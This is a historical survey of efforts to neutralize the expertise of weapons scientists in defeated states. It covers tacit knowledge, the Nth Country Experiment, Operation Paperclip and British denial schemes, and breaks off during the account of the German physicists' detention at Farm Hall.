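# Neutralizing the weapons expertise of scientists in defeated states

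## What weapons scientists know and why it outlasts the weapons

Neutralizing weapons expertise means keeping the scientists and engineers of a defeated or disarmed state from building its weapons again, for their own government or another. Since 1945, victors and inspectors have hired, deported, imprisoned, questioned, and killed these people, forbidden their work, and paid them to do civilian work. Most of the record comes from Germany after the Second World War and from Iraq between 1991 and the years after the 2003 invasion. The most recent case is Iran, whose nuclear scientists came under attack although nobody had occupied the country or forced it to surrender.

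Weapons expertise is the knowledge and skill that people need to design, build and test weapons, as distinct from the weapons themselves, the plants and the documents. Inspectors can count missiles and watch them being destroyed, but they cannot count what an engineer remembers, and the engineer keeps that knowledge after the missiles are gone. How much this expertise matters depends on how far an outsider could get with the documents alone.

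### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as drawings, formulas and reports. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and pass on mainly in person. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, because most people can do it but hardly anyone could explain how in writing.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives a weapons-related example from Iran's work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but a significant number of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. This happened because technicians had assembled the parts without fabric gloves, and a trace of sweat was enough to wreck a machine turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The Iranians worked out the cause themselves, after losing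 some centrifuges and probably some weeks.

It is a good example partly because the knowledge does not have to stay tacit. Once somebody has spotted the problem, "wear gloves" fits on a sign above the workbench. In other fields, machines have replaced tacit skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, recalls that the standard method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. The amount of tacit skill a weapons programme needs has therefore changed between 1945, 1991 and today, so evidence from one period applies imperfectly to another.

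### The argument that a weapon can be uninvented

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, used this distinction to argue against the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. Their article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), remains the standard statement of the case.

They argue that published physics will not vanish short of a social catastrophe, but that designing and making a bomb also takes tacit knowledge and skills that decay without practice. If the old designers die without teaching new ones, that knowledge is lost. A long enough halt (they suggest two generations) would uninvent the weapon in a limited sense, because a state that wanted it back would have to redo much of the inventing rather than simply copy surviving drawings and hardware. They see no reason in principle why recovering a lost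 skill should be easier than acquiring it was the first time.

Much of the evidence is historical. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. The nuclear physics had been in decent shape from the start. The extra people were needed for practical work: casting, machining, timing, and learning to handle plutonium, a metal nobody had made in quantity before.

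Attempts to copy the bomb went slowly. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had to justify asking for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. His team redid the calculations and experiments, and the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain was better placed because it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to skip the laborious part. The work still took from 1947 to 1952 and occupied more than a thousand staff on the weapon alone, and the resulting bomb differed from the original. According to US officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and then spent several years learning to make it work.

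MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield was within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgement where the programs fell short. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the craft but gave up. A newcomer with the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States ranged from about fifty to about seventy.

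The evidence that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge is weaker in places than it first looks, as the two sociologists acknowledge. The Soviet and British teams were building reactors and plutonium plants at the same time, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to play up their own judgement, although the minority who favoured a ban did not deny its role. A more serious problem is that the first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded. Some should have failed if the skill were as local and as hard to recover as the argument requires. The failures that writers often cite happened in the United States, where the second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, had formal access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests fizzled in 1953.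 Dennis treats this as an excellent illustration of missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately tried something Los Alamos had not done, and novel designs fail for many reasons.

The best evidence that weapons expertise decays comes from the American laboratories, where three years without testing were enough for a rich, fully staffed laboratory to start trusting its written knowledge too much. The United States stopped testing in 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of the three years, and those who stayed recalled that confidence in the computer calculations rose as their experienced colleagues left. When testing resumed, one underground test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affects a stored weapon.

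Three further concessions are relevant to defeated states. Anyone starting again would know that an atomic bomb can be built, which nobody knew in 1942. Related skills survive in civilian nuclear power and in ordinary explosives engineering. And a government content with a crude weapon might need much less skill. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi granted that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent taken that route.

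Two generations is far longer than any victor has occupied a modern industrial country. A rocket engineer who is 33 on the day of surrender has thirty working years left. In Germany or Iraq, then, waiting for skills to decay would have helped only slowly at best, and the immediate problem was the people who already had them.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The obvious challenge to this line of thought is an experiment at Livermore. In May 1964 the laboratory set out to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a credible one from unclassified literature. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that might be next to get the bomb. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates, began half-time. Robert Selden joined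 them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The three were to avoid all classified material and could put technical questions to the laboratory only in writing, so that a colleague's facial expression would not give anything away.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Livermore then sent them around the government to brief officials, and they learned how they had done only after their last talk. A weapons designer told them that the device, if built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025) recounts this part of the story in its edition of the declassified papers, from which government reviewers have cut nearly all the technical substance.

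The result is less discouraging than it first appears for anyone who hopes to control weapons by controlling people, because the three students produced only drawings and calculations. They made no plutonium, cast no explosive for a real weapon and trained no machinist, and those jobs were why Los Alamos needed so many people. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) therefore goes further than the experiment did when it draws the usual conclusion that access to uranium and plutonium, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. The laboratory's own estimate for a real Nth country assumed about $60 million, in the money of the day, for a reactor and processing plants, and about $10 million a year in running costs, including the salaries of several hundred people.

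The three physicists were also not quite the amateurs of legend. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, was asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it. He suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the use of Livermore's computers, and their written questions went to a committee of the weapons laboratory's senior staff, who played the part of an imaginary country's support staff. Some of Livermore's tacit knowledge probably reached them through the committee's answers, however carefully those were worded.

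Frank thought the isolation had also deprived the three of something vital, the need to explain and defend their work to a larger group of equally able colleagues. They lost time wording requests, and put some off for fear of looking foolish. They also chose the harder of two possible approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and admitted that the other would have been much quicker. Like Oppenheimer in 1942, they kept underestimating how long the remaining work would take.

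The experiment seriously weakens one step of the uninvention argument, because it shows that good physicists can work out a basic design from a library, and could do so sixty years ago. It doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because it never tested whether they could build the weapon. Iraq's programme came closer to testing that. It began in the mid-1970s, had money and a thorough collection of published literature, and bought much of its specialized equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it had neither a bomb nor a settled design. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a judgement that its "nuclear Achilles heel" was a shortage of skilled people, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also set the work back. Iraqi designers had drawn up at least five versions, each better than the one before, which an American weapons designer called primitive, and they were still learning when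 inspectors arrived in 1991.

Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it. That seems about right, and a delay of some years can greatly help anyone trying to talk, bribe or threaten a government out of its plans.

### One scientist or a whole team

Much of the knowledge in a weapons laboratory is spread across many people. At the American laboratories, younger designers had older ones check their results, and colleagues reviewed every design at length before it went into production. Factory workers had their own skills, and they in turn relied on the designers. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about parts that had been nicked or scratched.

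When an organization like that loses one designer, colleagues who have reviewed his work for years can carry on with it, though more slowly and with some gaps. If the whole group goes, nobody is left to guide new recruits through the ten-year apprenticeship. A rival who wants a programme, and not just advice, likewise does better to take a team along with its machinists and test equipment. Britain's twenty-odd veterans of Los Alamos had worked in many different parts of the laboratory, but between them they still could not reconstruct large pieces of the work.

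One person can still make a large difference when everything else is in place. In the 1930s, physicists who tried to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from published papers often failed until they hired someone who had worked on the original at Berkeley. Dennis thinks Iran did something similar when it reportedly brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to help with detonators.

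Such hiring seems to be rare. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its unemployed bomb designers would sell their expertise to states such as Libya, North Korea or Iran. Carrigan finds that no mass exodus followed. States that built nuclear weapons almost always used their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad early on, often under the label of civilian nuclear energy. If that holds generally, guarding a list of famous scientists will miss much of the problem, because the next generation are still students.

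The state around the scientists matters as much as the scientists do. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of people, materials, institutions and shared beliefs that breaks down without continued funding, recruitment and political support. Defeat can cut off all three at once. Ritchie adds that a disarmed state that makes rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed.

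### What victors want, and what they can do

A victor may want these people for its own programmes (exploitation), or it may want to keep them out of a rival's reach, whether or not it has any use for them (denial). It may also want to learn how far the work got, where the materials went, and who gave the orders.

These aims conflict. A government that is recruiting a scientist has reason not to examine his past closely, which was a persistent problem in Paperclip, the American programme that brought German and Austrian specialists to the United States from 1945. Investigators need witnesses near their old workshops and colleagues, while denial may require moving them far away. A scientist who expects to lose his freedom or his trade for admitting to weapons work will admit to as little as he can, while one who hopes his questioners will hire him may exaggerate what he did. Denial can even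 be self-defeating, since a rival can readily hire a specialist whom the victor forbids to work and does not pay.

What a victor can do about weapons expertise depends on who governs the defeated country. Germany surrendered unconditionally in May 1945, and in June the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France declared that they had assumed supreme authority there. With no German government to stop them, they could arrest a German physicist, read his notebooks, put him and his family on a train, forbid his line of research or decide who might employ him. The main constraint on each occupier was that a scientist it treated badly might flee to another's zone.

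Iraq's government stayed in power after losing the war over Kuwait in 1991. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It assigned chemical and biological weapons and missiles to a new commission, UNSCOM, and the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could enter sites, destroy equipment and ask to speak to people, but they could not arrest scientists, offer them a livelihood or protect them from the police. The state under inspection paid the scientists' salaries and often sent a minder to listen to their interviews. Afterwards, they went home to a country that Saddam Hussein still ran. Sanctions and the threat of bombing put pressure on the government but did little to make it safer for scientists to talk. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview people in private or abroad, but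 scientists could still fear for relatives they might leave behind. Within months, American and British troops had invaded and held an occupier's powers over many of the same people.

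## The American and British removal of German specialists

American and British troops entered Germany in 1945 with lists of scientists to find. Another list turned up in a toilet at Bonn University. *What Was Operation Paperclip?* describes this document, the Osenberg List, as a catalogue of the scientists and engineers whom the Third Reich had put to work. A US Army officer used it to draw up a shorter list of rocket engineers, with Wernher von Braun, the technical leader of the V-2 missile programme, at the top. Interrogations supplied more names. According to Hagmann's *Physicists as reparations?* (2023), Allied intelligence teams had written more than 3,000 reports on German laboratories and companies by 1947, and these also identified the key people in each place.

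In July 1945 the United States set up a programme to bring selected German specialists to the country. It was first called Overcast and later Paperclip, after the clips on the candidates' files. Its official purpose was to shorten the war against Japan, but Japan surrendered in August, and von Braun and the first group of rocket engineers did not arrive until September. Hunt (1991) recounts in *Secret Agenda* that a War Department spokesman told the press the scientists were coming and that there would be "no interviews, no itineraries, no pictures". Despite these restrictions, the New York Times was reporting on their arrival by November.

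The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, which ran the programme until 1962, worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces. Its members came from army, navy and air intelligence and from the State Department. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*, the agency compiled the dossiers and dealt with the British officers who ran a similar project. Its targets went well beyond rocketry. Its *Objective List of German and Austrian Scientists* (1947) has 1,600 names, including a parachute specialist already in Ohio and Otto Ambros, a chemical weapons expert who later stood trial for war crimes.

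### From dossier to citizenship

Hagmann has traced the file of one recruit, Hans Ziegler, in the American archives. Ziegler was an electrical engineer from Munich. During the war he worked for an insulator manufacturer in Selb, Bavaria, where his department supplied the German army and air force with fuses for bombs, shells and mines. Most recruits first heard from the American military government, but Ziegler went looking for an American job himself.

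Before hiring anyone for a military laboratory, the authorities checked his criminal record and political past and questioned his referees. Membership of the Nazi Party did not rule him out. Ziegler got his first contract in March 1947 from the US Army Signal Corps, whose laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, worked on radar, batteries and electronics. He left for America while a German denazification court was still considering his case, and the court eventually dropped the proceedings because he was absent.

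Ziegler arrived without a valid visa, so the army kept him in its custody. An officer reported regularly on his performance and his behaviour in and out of work, and investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949, after two years in custody, the Signal Corps sent him on a business trip to Niagara Falls with an officer as escort. The two men crossed into Canada, and Ziegler acquired legal status when they re-entered the United States. Some of the rocket engineers in Texas did the same through Mexico. Ziegler became a permanent resident in 1952, at a ceremony held beneath a row of photographs of atomic bomb tests, and a citizen in 1954.

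By then he was a recruiter himself. In November 1952 he joined an army delegation that went to Vienna, Heidelberg, Salzburg and Berlin to hire 60 young experts, and he advised the army on how to attract them. Pay was a large part of the attraction, since American salaries were far higher than West German ones.

Custody gave the army a good deal of control over people who were supposedly there by choice. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech semiconductor physicist who arrived at Fort Monmouth in the same year as Ziegler, had to ask for his release to take a better-paid job in industry in 1952. Recruits still had much better prospects than most of their colleagues in occupied Germany, and many stayed. Harold Zahl, the laboratories' director of research, wrote that of the first 16 to become residents, 11 were still there some twenty years later.

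### From exploitation to denial

Denying German specialists to the Soviet Union was part of American policy before the first rocket engineers crossed the Atlantic. American troops had overrun much of Saxony and Thuringia, which they were due to hand to the Soviet Union on 1 July 1945, and in the last weeks before the handover they removed scientists from the area. One man in Bitterfeld was ordered to be in the town square at one o'clock the next afternoon with his family and whatever they could carry, and was told they need not bring winter clothing. By 1947 the evacuation had moved about 1,800 scientists and technicians and 3,700 relatives.

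The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, the home of the optics firm Carl Zeiss, to Heidenheim in the American zone. Only a small number of the scientists received American job offers. One was Alexander Smakula, the inventor of anti-reflective lens coatings, who had first appeared on a British list. The Americans got him by trading another crystal specialist to British intelligence. Smakula later became a professor at MIT.

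Most of the evacuees stayed in Germany, where the Americans had taken away their laboratories and often had nothing to offer in return. Many filed claims for compensation, which the United States settled in 1948 for 69.5 million Reichsmarks, just before a currency reform destroyed most of the money's value. Werner Kliefoth, a nuclear physicist who was then mayor of Heidenheim, called the lost scientists "physicists as reparations" and complained in 1947 that Germany could rebuild a dismantled factory but could not replace them.

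As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the Americans became less interested in using specialists' skills and more concerned about where the specialists might go. The best evidence of this is *Nominations of Austrian Scientists to Critical List*, which the CIA's scientific intelligence office wrote in April 1949 at the request of the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency. Its four parts include List A, of scientists in Austria whom it was highly desirable to keep from the Soviets, and List B, of less important ones to be considered if the United States acquired more means of denying scientists to the Soviets. List D names two men already under Soviet control whom the West would like to have.

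List C contains people of Austrian origin who were living abroad and "whose return should be forestalled at all costs". Among them were the eminent physicists Lise Meitner in Stockholm, Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich and Erwin Schrödinger in Dublin. None of them had worked on German weapons during the war. They were listed because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone of Austria, and a professor who returned might end up working for the Soviet Union. In general, the nominations did not depend closely on weapons work. Hans Thirring, on List A, was by the CIA's own account devoting all his efforts to pacifism and philosophy.

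In nuclear physics, the field that most worried the CIA, American policy came close to keeping German specialists from the Russians without using their expertise. In November 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, strongly recommended that foreign physicists have no contact with the American atomic programme, because he feared for its secrets. He did not object to a few carefully screened physicists settling in the United States and working on something else. A nuclear specialist could therefore be important enough to keep from the Russians but have no obvious American employer. *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes Groves's memorandum, which was about the German chemist Otto Hahn.

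The CIA put Edith Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialized in radioactive elements, on List B and noted that she had last worked in a factory that made simple medicines and kitchen scouring materials. She and her husband reached New York in June 1953. She lodged at first in the Hotel Alamac in Manhattan, which the agency used for recruits who were still in military custody, without a contract or a visa. Most government laboratories were not interested, or expected trouble getting her a security clearance, so the agency wrote to more than 20 large companies, including Shell, Ford and General Motors. Monsanto hired her in January 1954, after more than six months of interviews.

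The agency had this problem repeatedly. In March 1951 it asked the National Council of Independent Schools to help place German and Austrian scientists. In correspondence kept by the CIA (1951), the council's secretary doubted that research specialists would want to teach in secondary schools. He offered to put a notice in a mailing to his 800 members, but said he would need permission because the matter was classified.

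By 1954 the agency had a formal rule that a specialist belonged on its contracting list if he could make an extremely valuable contribution to American defence, or if his work for a potential enemy would be a serious threat. Its director, Crabbe (1954), explained this rule to the CIA. He preferred men between 30 and 50, because older men had most of their productive years behind them.

### How many people came

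Accounts of Paperclip give figures that look incompatible, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 642 | Specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes, a few of them neither German nor Austrian (Hagmann) | May 1945 to December 1952 |
| About 900 | German and Austrian specialists, as estimated by the historian Michael Neufeld (Hagmann) | Not stated |
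| 1,600 | Names on the target list, most of whom were still in Europe (Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency) | January 1947 |
| At least 1,600 | Scientists together with their dependents (Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments) | 1945 to the early 1970s |
| About 1,600 | Scientists, engineers and technicians, in most popular accounts | 1945 to 1959 |
| 1,704 | Names in the surviving case files, including people who never left Europe (Hagmann) | 1945 to 1958 |

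The figure of 642 is the firmest, because it counts arrivals between two dates. If about 1,600 specialists had come by 1959, nearly a thousand of them must have arrived in the previous seven years, well after the famous rocket teams. That does not fit Neufeld's estimate for Germans and Austrians, though it isn't impossible, since recruiting continued under other names (Project 63, then the Defense Scientist Immigration Program) and took in people from other countries. The 1,600 figure seems to have originally included scientists' families or counted names on a wish list.

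The case files don't show exactly who came to the United States. The National Archives describes them as dossiers on more than 1,500 people who did, but Hagmann found that some of those people never came. At least one man who came, von Braun, is missing from the files because the archives never received his dossier.

### The British lists and Operation Surgeon

Britain did much the same as the United States, but with less money. Its forces took 250 scientists, along with their families, out of areas they were about to hand over to the Soviet Union. They also moved missile technicians from around Nordhausen, where the V-2 factory was, to Cuxhaven on the North Sea. According to Hall's *A Completely Open Race* (2019), Britain recruited more than 800 scientists, engineers and technicians in total.

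The usual account of Operation Surgeon, the British programme for German aeronautics, is that officials listed 1,500 scientists and technicians for removal from Germany "whether they like it or not", and that about 100 of those moved in 1946 and 1947 chose to work in Britain. The first figure seems to come from the British archives' summary of a government file they opened in 2006. Hall cites that file several times but gives neither number, so both need some caution. They are at least compatible with the larger total, since the 1,500 were people Britain wanted out of Soviet reach, most of whom it did not intend to employ, and the 100 would be one field's recruits over two years.

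Some of the specialists may not have had a choice. According to DW's *Secret Documents* (2007), which cites a Guardian report on declassified files, a British unit abducted German scientists for several years after the war and put them to work in ministries and companies.

The British offer was often the worst available to scientists who did have a choice. Hall gives average British pay as 400 Reichsmarks a month, against 800 to 8,000 from the Soviets, who added double rations and parcels of chocolate and cigarettes. The British usually paid an expert a small fee to write up his wartime research and then sent him home, where the occupiers' restrictions on research often kept him from working. British officials wondered whether the "virtual certainty of mental starvation" was a worse deterrent than hunger. One German naval technician remarked that the British and Americans might as well have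 agreed with the Russians to drive all the valuable technicians east.

In late 1946 the British opened a reception centre in London. It had a swimming pool and film shows, and 25 to 30 specialists at a time could stay there for up to six weeks while companies and research establishments assessed them. In December a cabinet committee under the prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed in principle to deny the Soviet Union any specialist within British reach who could add substantially to its war potential. This was less than two months after Osoaviakhim, the mass deportation of specialists from the Soviet zone.

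The main instrument was a chain of hotels. Under a scheme called Matchbox, the British housed scientists and their families in places such as the spa town of Bad Hermannsborn, which had room for about 200 people, until they had jobs. By April 1948, 321 specialists had passed through and the government was paying 286 of them as consultants. The scheme also attracted some odd applicants, including a man who sought protection by offering a death ray that he said would work against atom bombs, gangsters and garden pests. Bertie Blount, an occupation official who disliked the scheme, complained that guests were settling in permanently at the British taxpayer's expense.

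Officials also tried to place specialists with private firms in Britain or in more distant friendly countries, and Australia took about 150. Those sent to Australia were of no direct use to British industry, but the move kept them far from the Soviet Union.

### The dispute over Nazi records

American policy officially excluded "ardent Nazis", but who counted as ardent was open to argument. Many German scientists had belonged to the party or an affiliate, and most of them said they had joined as a formality.

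Navy Captain Bosquet Wev, the director of the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, bluntly attacked the rule in March 1948, when the State Department was slow to approve immigration for his recruits. He wrote to the department that officials he agreed with no longer considered Nazism a serious security concern compared with communism, and that continuing to worry about it was "beating a dead Nazi horse". In April he told his superiors that investigators had found most German scientists to be members of the Nazi Party or its affiliates, nearly all because of pressures that affected every German citizen. He warned that further delay might put these men and their knowledge in Russian hands. Two years earlier, Lord Jowitt, the British Lord Chancellor, had told the House of Lords that the recruits probably were Nazis and that he was willing to take the risk as long as they had something to teach.

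Critics accuse Wev's agency of having unfavourable security reports rewritten to get its recruits past the State Department. The case of Hubertus Strughold, which the advisory committee's staff examined in 1995, shows how a file could also become more favourable without anyone altering the documents in it. Strughold had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine. In an April 1947 report, American intelligence inferred from his successful career under Hitler that he must have been in full accord with Nazism. His colleagues called him indifferent or anti-Nazi. Wev himself gave him a security certificate in September 1948, six months after complaining to the State Department about the difficulty of getting recruits through. Four years later, Strughold answered "Not in my opinion" when asked on a civil service form whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organization.

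The committee's staff found it troubling that the standard had been "not an ardent Nazi." Their concern seems justified, because Wev was addressing the specialists' loyalty, and what they had done was the more serious question. Arthur Rudolph, an engineer on the V-2 project, left the United States in 1984 after the Justice Department uncovered his part in the persecution of prisoners at the Nordhausen factory. Walter Schreiber, who had been instrumental in medical experiments on concentration camp inmates, fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. The investigations that Wev found excessive might have revealed more about both men than their party membership would have.

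The Americans did sometimes act on suspicions about a specialist's past. Georg Rickhey, a Nordhausen official who arrived in 1946, left the following year to face an American military tribunal, which acquitted him. In Austria the Americans cancelled the contract of at least one corrosion expert over his political past. But Watkins (2014) calls Kurt Debus an ardent Nazi in *Operation Paperclip*, a review in a CIA journal of Annie Jacobsen's book on the programme, and Debus went on to head the launch centre at Cape Canaveral.

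Wev's fear of the Soviet Union was better founded than his excuses for party members. Some people who lost their jobs through denazification did go on to work for the Russians. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency's *Critical List of Austrian Scientists* (1949), which draws on reports from American forces in Austria, describes an engineer who had worked on the V-2's telemetry. After three months of Western interrogation in 1947, he returned to Vienna, could not get his old post back because of his Nazi past, and wrote several papers on the V-2 for the Russians. Herbert Cremer, a chemical engineer who advised the British occupation on science, thought it the "height of folly" to apply the denazification agreement literally while the Soviets ignored it.

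Keeping specialists out of Soviet reach is a reasonable argument for letting a minor party member keep his laboratory in Vienna, but a much weaker one for giving a suspected war criminal an American salary, because imprisoning him would also keep him out of Soviet reach.

By the mid-1950s the screeners were mostly looking for communists. Candidates in Germany took polygraph tests, and Gernot Winkler, an Austrian with a cousin behind the Iron Curtain, answered questions for two hours in Munich in 1956. Testing candidates did not guard against spying by American officials. In 1967 an American court sent William Whalen, a former director of the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, to prison for passing military secrets to the Soviet Union.

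### What the recruits contributed

Von Braun's famous group of rocket engineers developed the US Army's Redstone and Jupiter missiles, and about 120 of his German colleagues worked on the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon. This was the clearest case of a victor taking a whole team and keeping it together. The United States benefited, as one would expect given that weapons designers hold some of their knowledge collectively.

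Other recruits joined American laboratories singly or in small groups. Fort Monmouth took at least 50 of them, at a time when many American physicists were leaving government work for universities and industry. Ziegler helped put solar cells on American satellites and ended his career in charge of 400 people. Winkler, who was working in a distillery when the army found him, ran the US Naval Observatory's time service for thirty years. In 1959 Lehovec patented a way of electrically isolating components on a single piece of semiconductor, an important step towards the integrated circuit. He had left the army's laboratories for a private company seven years earlier, so it is hard to say how much credit Paperclip deserves beyond bringing him to the United States.

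Many others were less impressive. In March 1951 the commandant of the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine asked for more first-class Germans. He reported that several of the first group, from which he had already removed the weaker members, had been of real value. He wrote that the group that arrived in 1949 was less competent on the whole and would also need weaker members removed. Some decline was likely once the best people had jobs, but the policy of denying specialists to rivals probably made it worse, since an agency that hires people to keep them from a rival will be less selective about their ability.

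### Whether denial worked

The CIA's *German Scientists* (1950), an internal memorandum, called the denial programme "almost a complete failure". The Soviet Union had taken many of the leading nuclear specialists before the programme was fully under way. The Americans then tried job offers, reopened laboratories and extra rations, but they never settled on a firm policy, and US immigration rules hindered them. As early as July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Germany, had recommended abandoning denial within the American zones and evacuating the important specialists with their families. Washington relaxed the immigration controls, which brought in many recruits but, in the CIA's view, did little to stop the Soviet atomic programme from getting the people it wanted.

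The memorandum describes the case of Josef Schintlmeister, an Austrian nuclear physicist already working in the Soviet Union. Soon after the rules changed, he came to the American zone on a recruiting trip for the Russians. The Americans could not make him a firm job offer. They considered kidnapping him, and also making the Soviets think he was compromised, but nothing came of either plan and he went back to Russia.

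Little kept specialists in place unless they had a job offer. They needed permission to leave Germany, but the U.S. Air Force's *German Scientists* (1950) admitted that nothing stopped those who were refused from "merely walking across the border" into the French or Soviet zone. By then the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency had concluded that the only sure method was to move specialists to friendly territory. It also advised against refusing them short trips to friendly countries, since a refusal might annoy them and make them more receptive to a Soviet offer.

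Many specialists did not want to be removed. At least half a dozen people on the agency's 1949 list for Austria had turned down Paperclip contracts, including one who had become part-owner of a company. Heinrich Reindorf had gone home after fourteen months of work on jet engines at Wright Field in Ohio and did not want a second contract. Georg Stetter, a nuclear physicist, had held a contract "for denial purposes", and it had run out. Georg Joos, a physicist from the Jena group, returned to Germany after a few years. Such returns were not necessarily failures, since a man who went back to a West German university was still working on the Western side.

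The CIA's verdict is probably too harsh on the effort as a whole. Its examples all come from the atomic programme, where the Soviets had moved first, and its writer was arguing against new controls he thought would waste effort. The results look better in aviation. British intelligence reported in April 1948 that the design departments of Junkers, Heinkel and BMW, which the Soviets had re-established under their own management, had fallen behind because the evacuations had taken some good specialists from each. British agents in Germany judged a first-rate man's value mainly by the time he saved, and thought that denial "may have delayed Russian developments" but had hardly prevented them.

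The most effective measure was probably the crude one the Americans and British took in the summer of 1945, when they moved people by the hundred before the Soviets arrived. Later they were bidding for individuals who could compare offers or stay at home. The CIA memorandum concluded that scientists needed a real scientific and economic reason to remain in the West, and that this meant solving the problem of Germany itself. As late as March 1950, Matchbox gave a two-year contract to Paul Schröder, a rocket mathematician who had fallen on hard times after working for the British. Britain closed the scheme in 1951. By then, according to Hall, most scientists in West Germany saw the Soviet Union as a danger, and few still considered it a possible employer.

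## The detention of German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall

General Groves did not want German physicists to work in the American atomic programme or for anyone else. In the spring of 1945 the Americans and British seized the leading ones. They had no jobs to offer them, so they held ten without charge until January 1946.

The search had begun in the autumn of 1943, when Groves set up an intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies and find out how far the German bomb project had got. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist writing in The New York Review of Books in 1992, thinks Samuel Goudsmit was a good choice for its chief scientist. Goudsmit was Dutch by birth and knew many of the Germans personally. He was not a nuclear physicist and knew little about the American bomb, so he could question prisoners without giving much away. Alsos worked first in Italy, but it began to learn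 the facts only when it entered Paris with the first Allied troops and interviewed the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory the Germans had used. It then rounded up German scientists as the armies advanced into Germany.

Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and the most eminent physicist in the project, had moved with much of his Berlin institute to Hechingen, a small town in the south-west. French troops reached the area first, and Alsos arrived within hours, according to David Cassidy's introduction to Heisenberg's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. According to Gottstein's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016), an American team found a small test reactor in nearby Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction. Heisenberg had left to join his family in Urfeld, where Alsos captured him on 4 May. *Bruno Touschek in Germany after the War* (2019)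 maps his journey there.

By 8 May the mission had confirmed that Germany had no bomb, so the Allies did not need to detain anyone to find that out. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995) concludes that Groves apparently wanted to keep the men out of Soviet and French hands. Hechingen was under French occupation, and Joliot-Curie, the obvious employer for German physicists in France, was a Communist. Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered nuclear fission, and Max von Laue, who had done no fission research, were on the list partly because the Allies hoped that these two senior men would influence the rebuilding of German science.

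### Guests on parole

The British officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, had orders to treat the men as guests and to let nobody contact them without permission from headquarters. His reports, *Operation Epsilon* (1945), describe two months of moving between houses in France and Belgium while London and Washington decided what to do with them. At Versailles the party slept on camp beds in a centre for interrogating Nazi scientists and industrialists, and complained of being treated like war criminals. They begged Rittner to contact Joliot-Curie, who they were sure would help them, but he refused. At a villa outside Paris, the neighbours suspected Rittner of hiding Marshal Pétain. Hahn and von Laue, both in their sixties, ran round the garden there at six in the morning in their underpants.

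On 3 July the British flew the ten scientists to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge that their secret service had used for agents. R. V. Jones, a senior British intelligence scientist, had proposed the house after hearing that an American general wanted to shoot the physicists to solve the problem of German nuclear physics.

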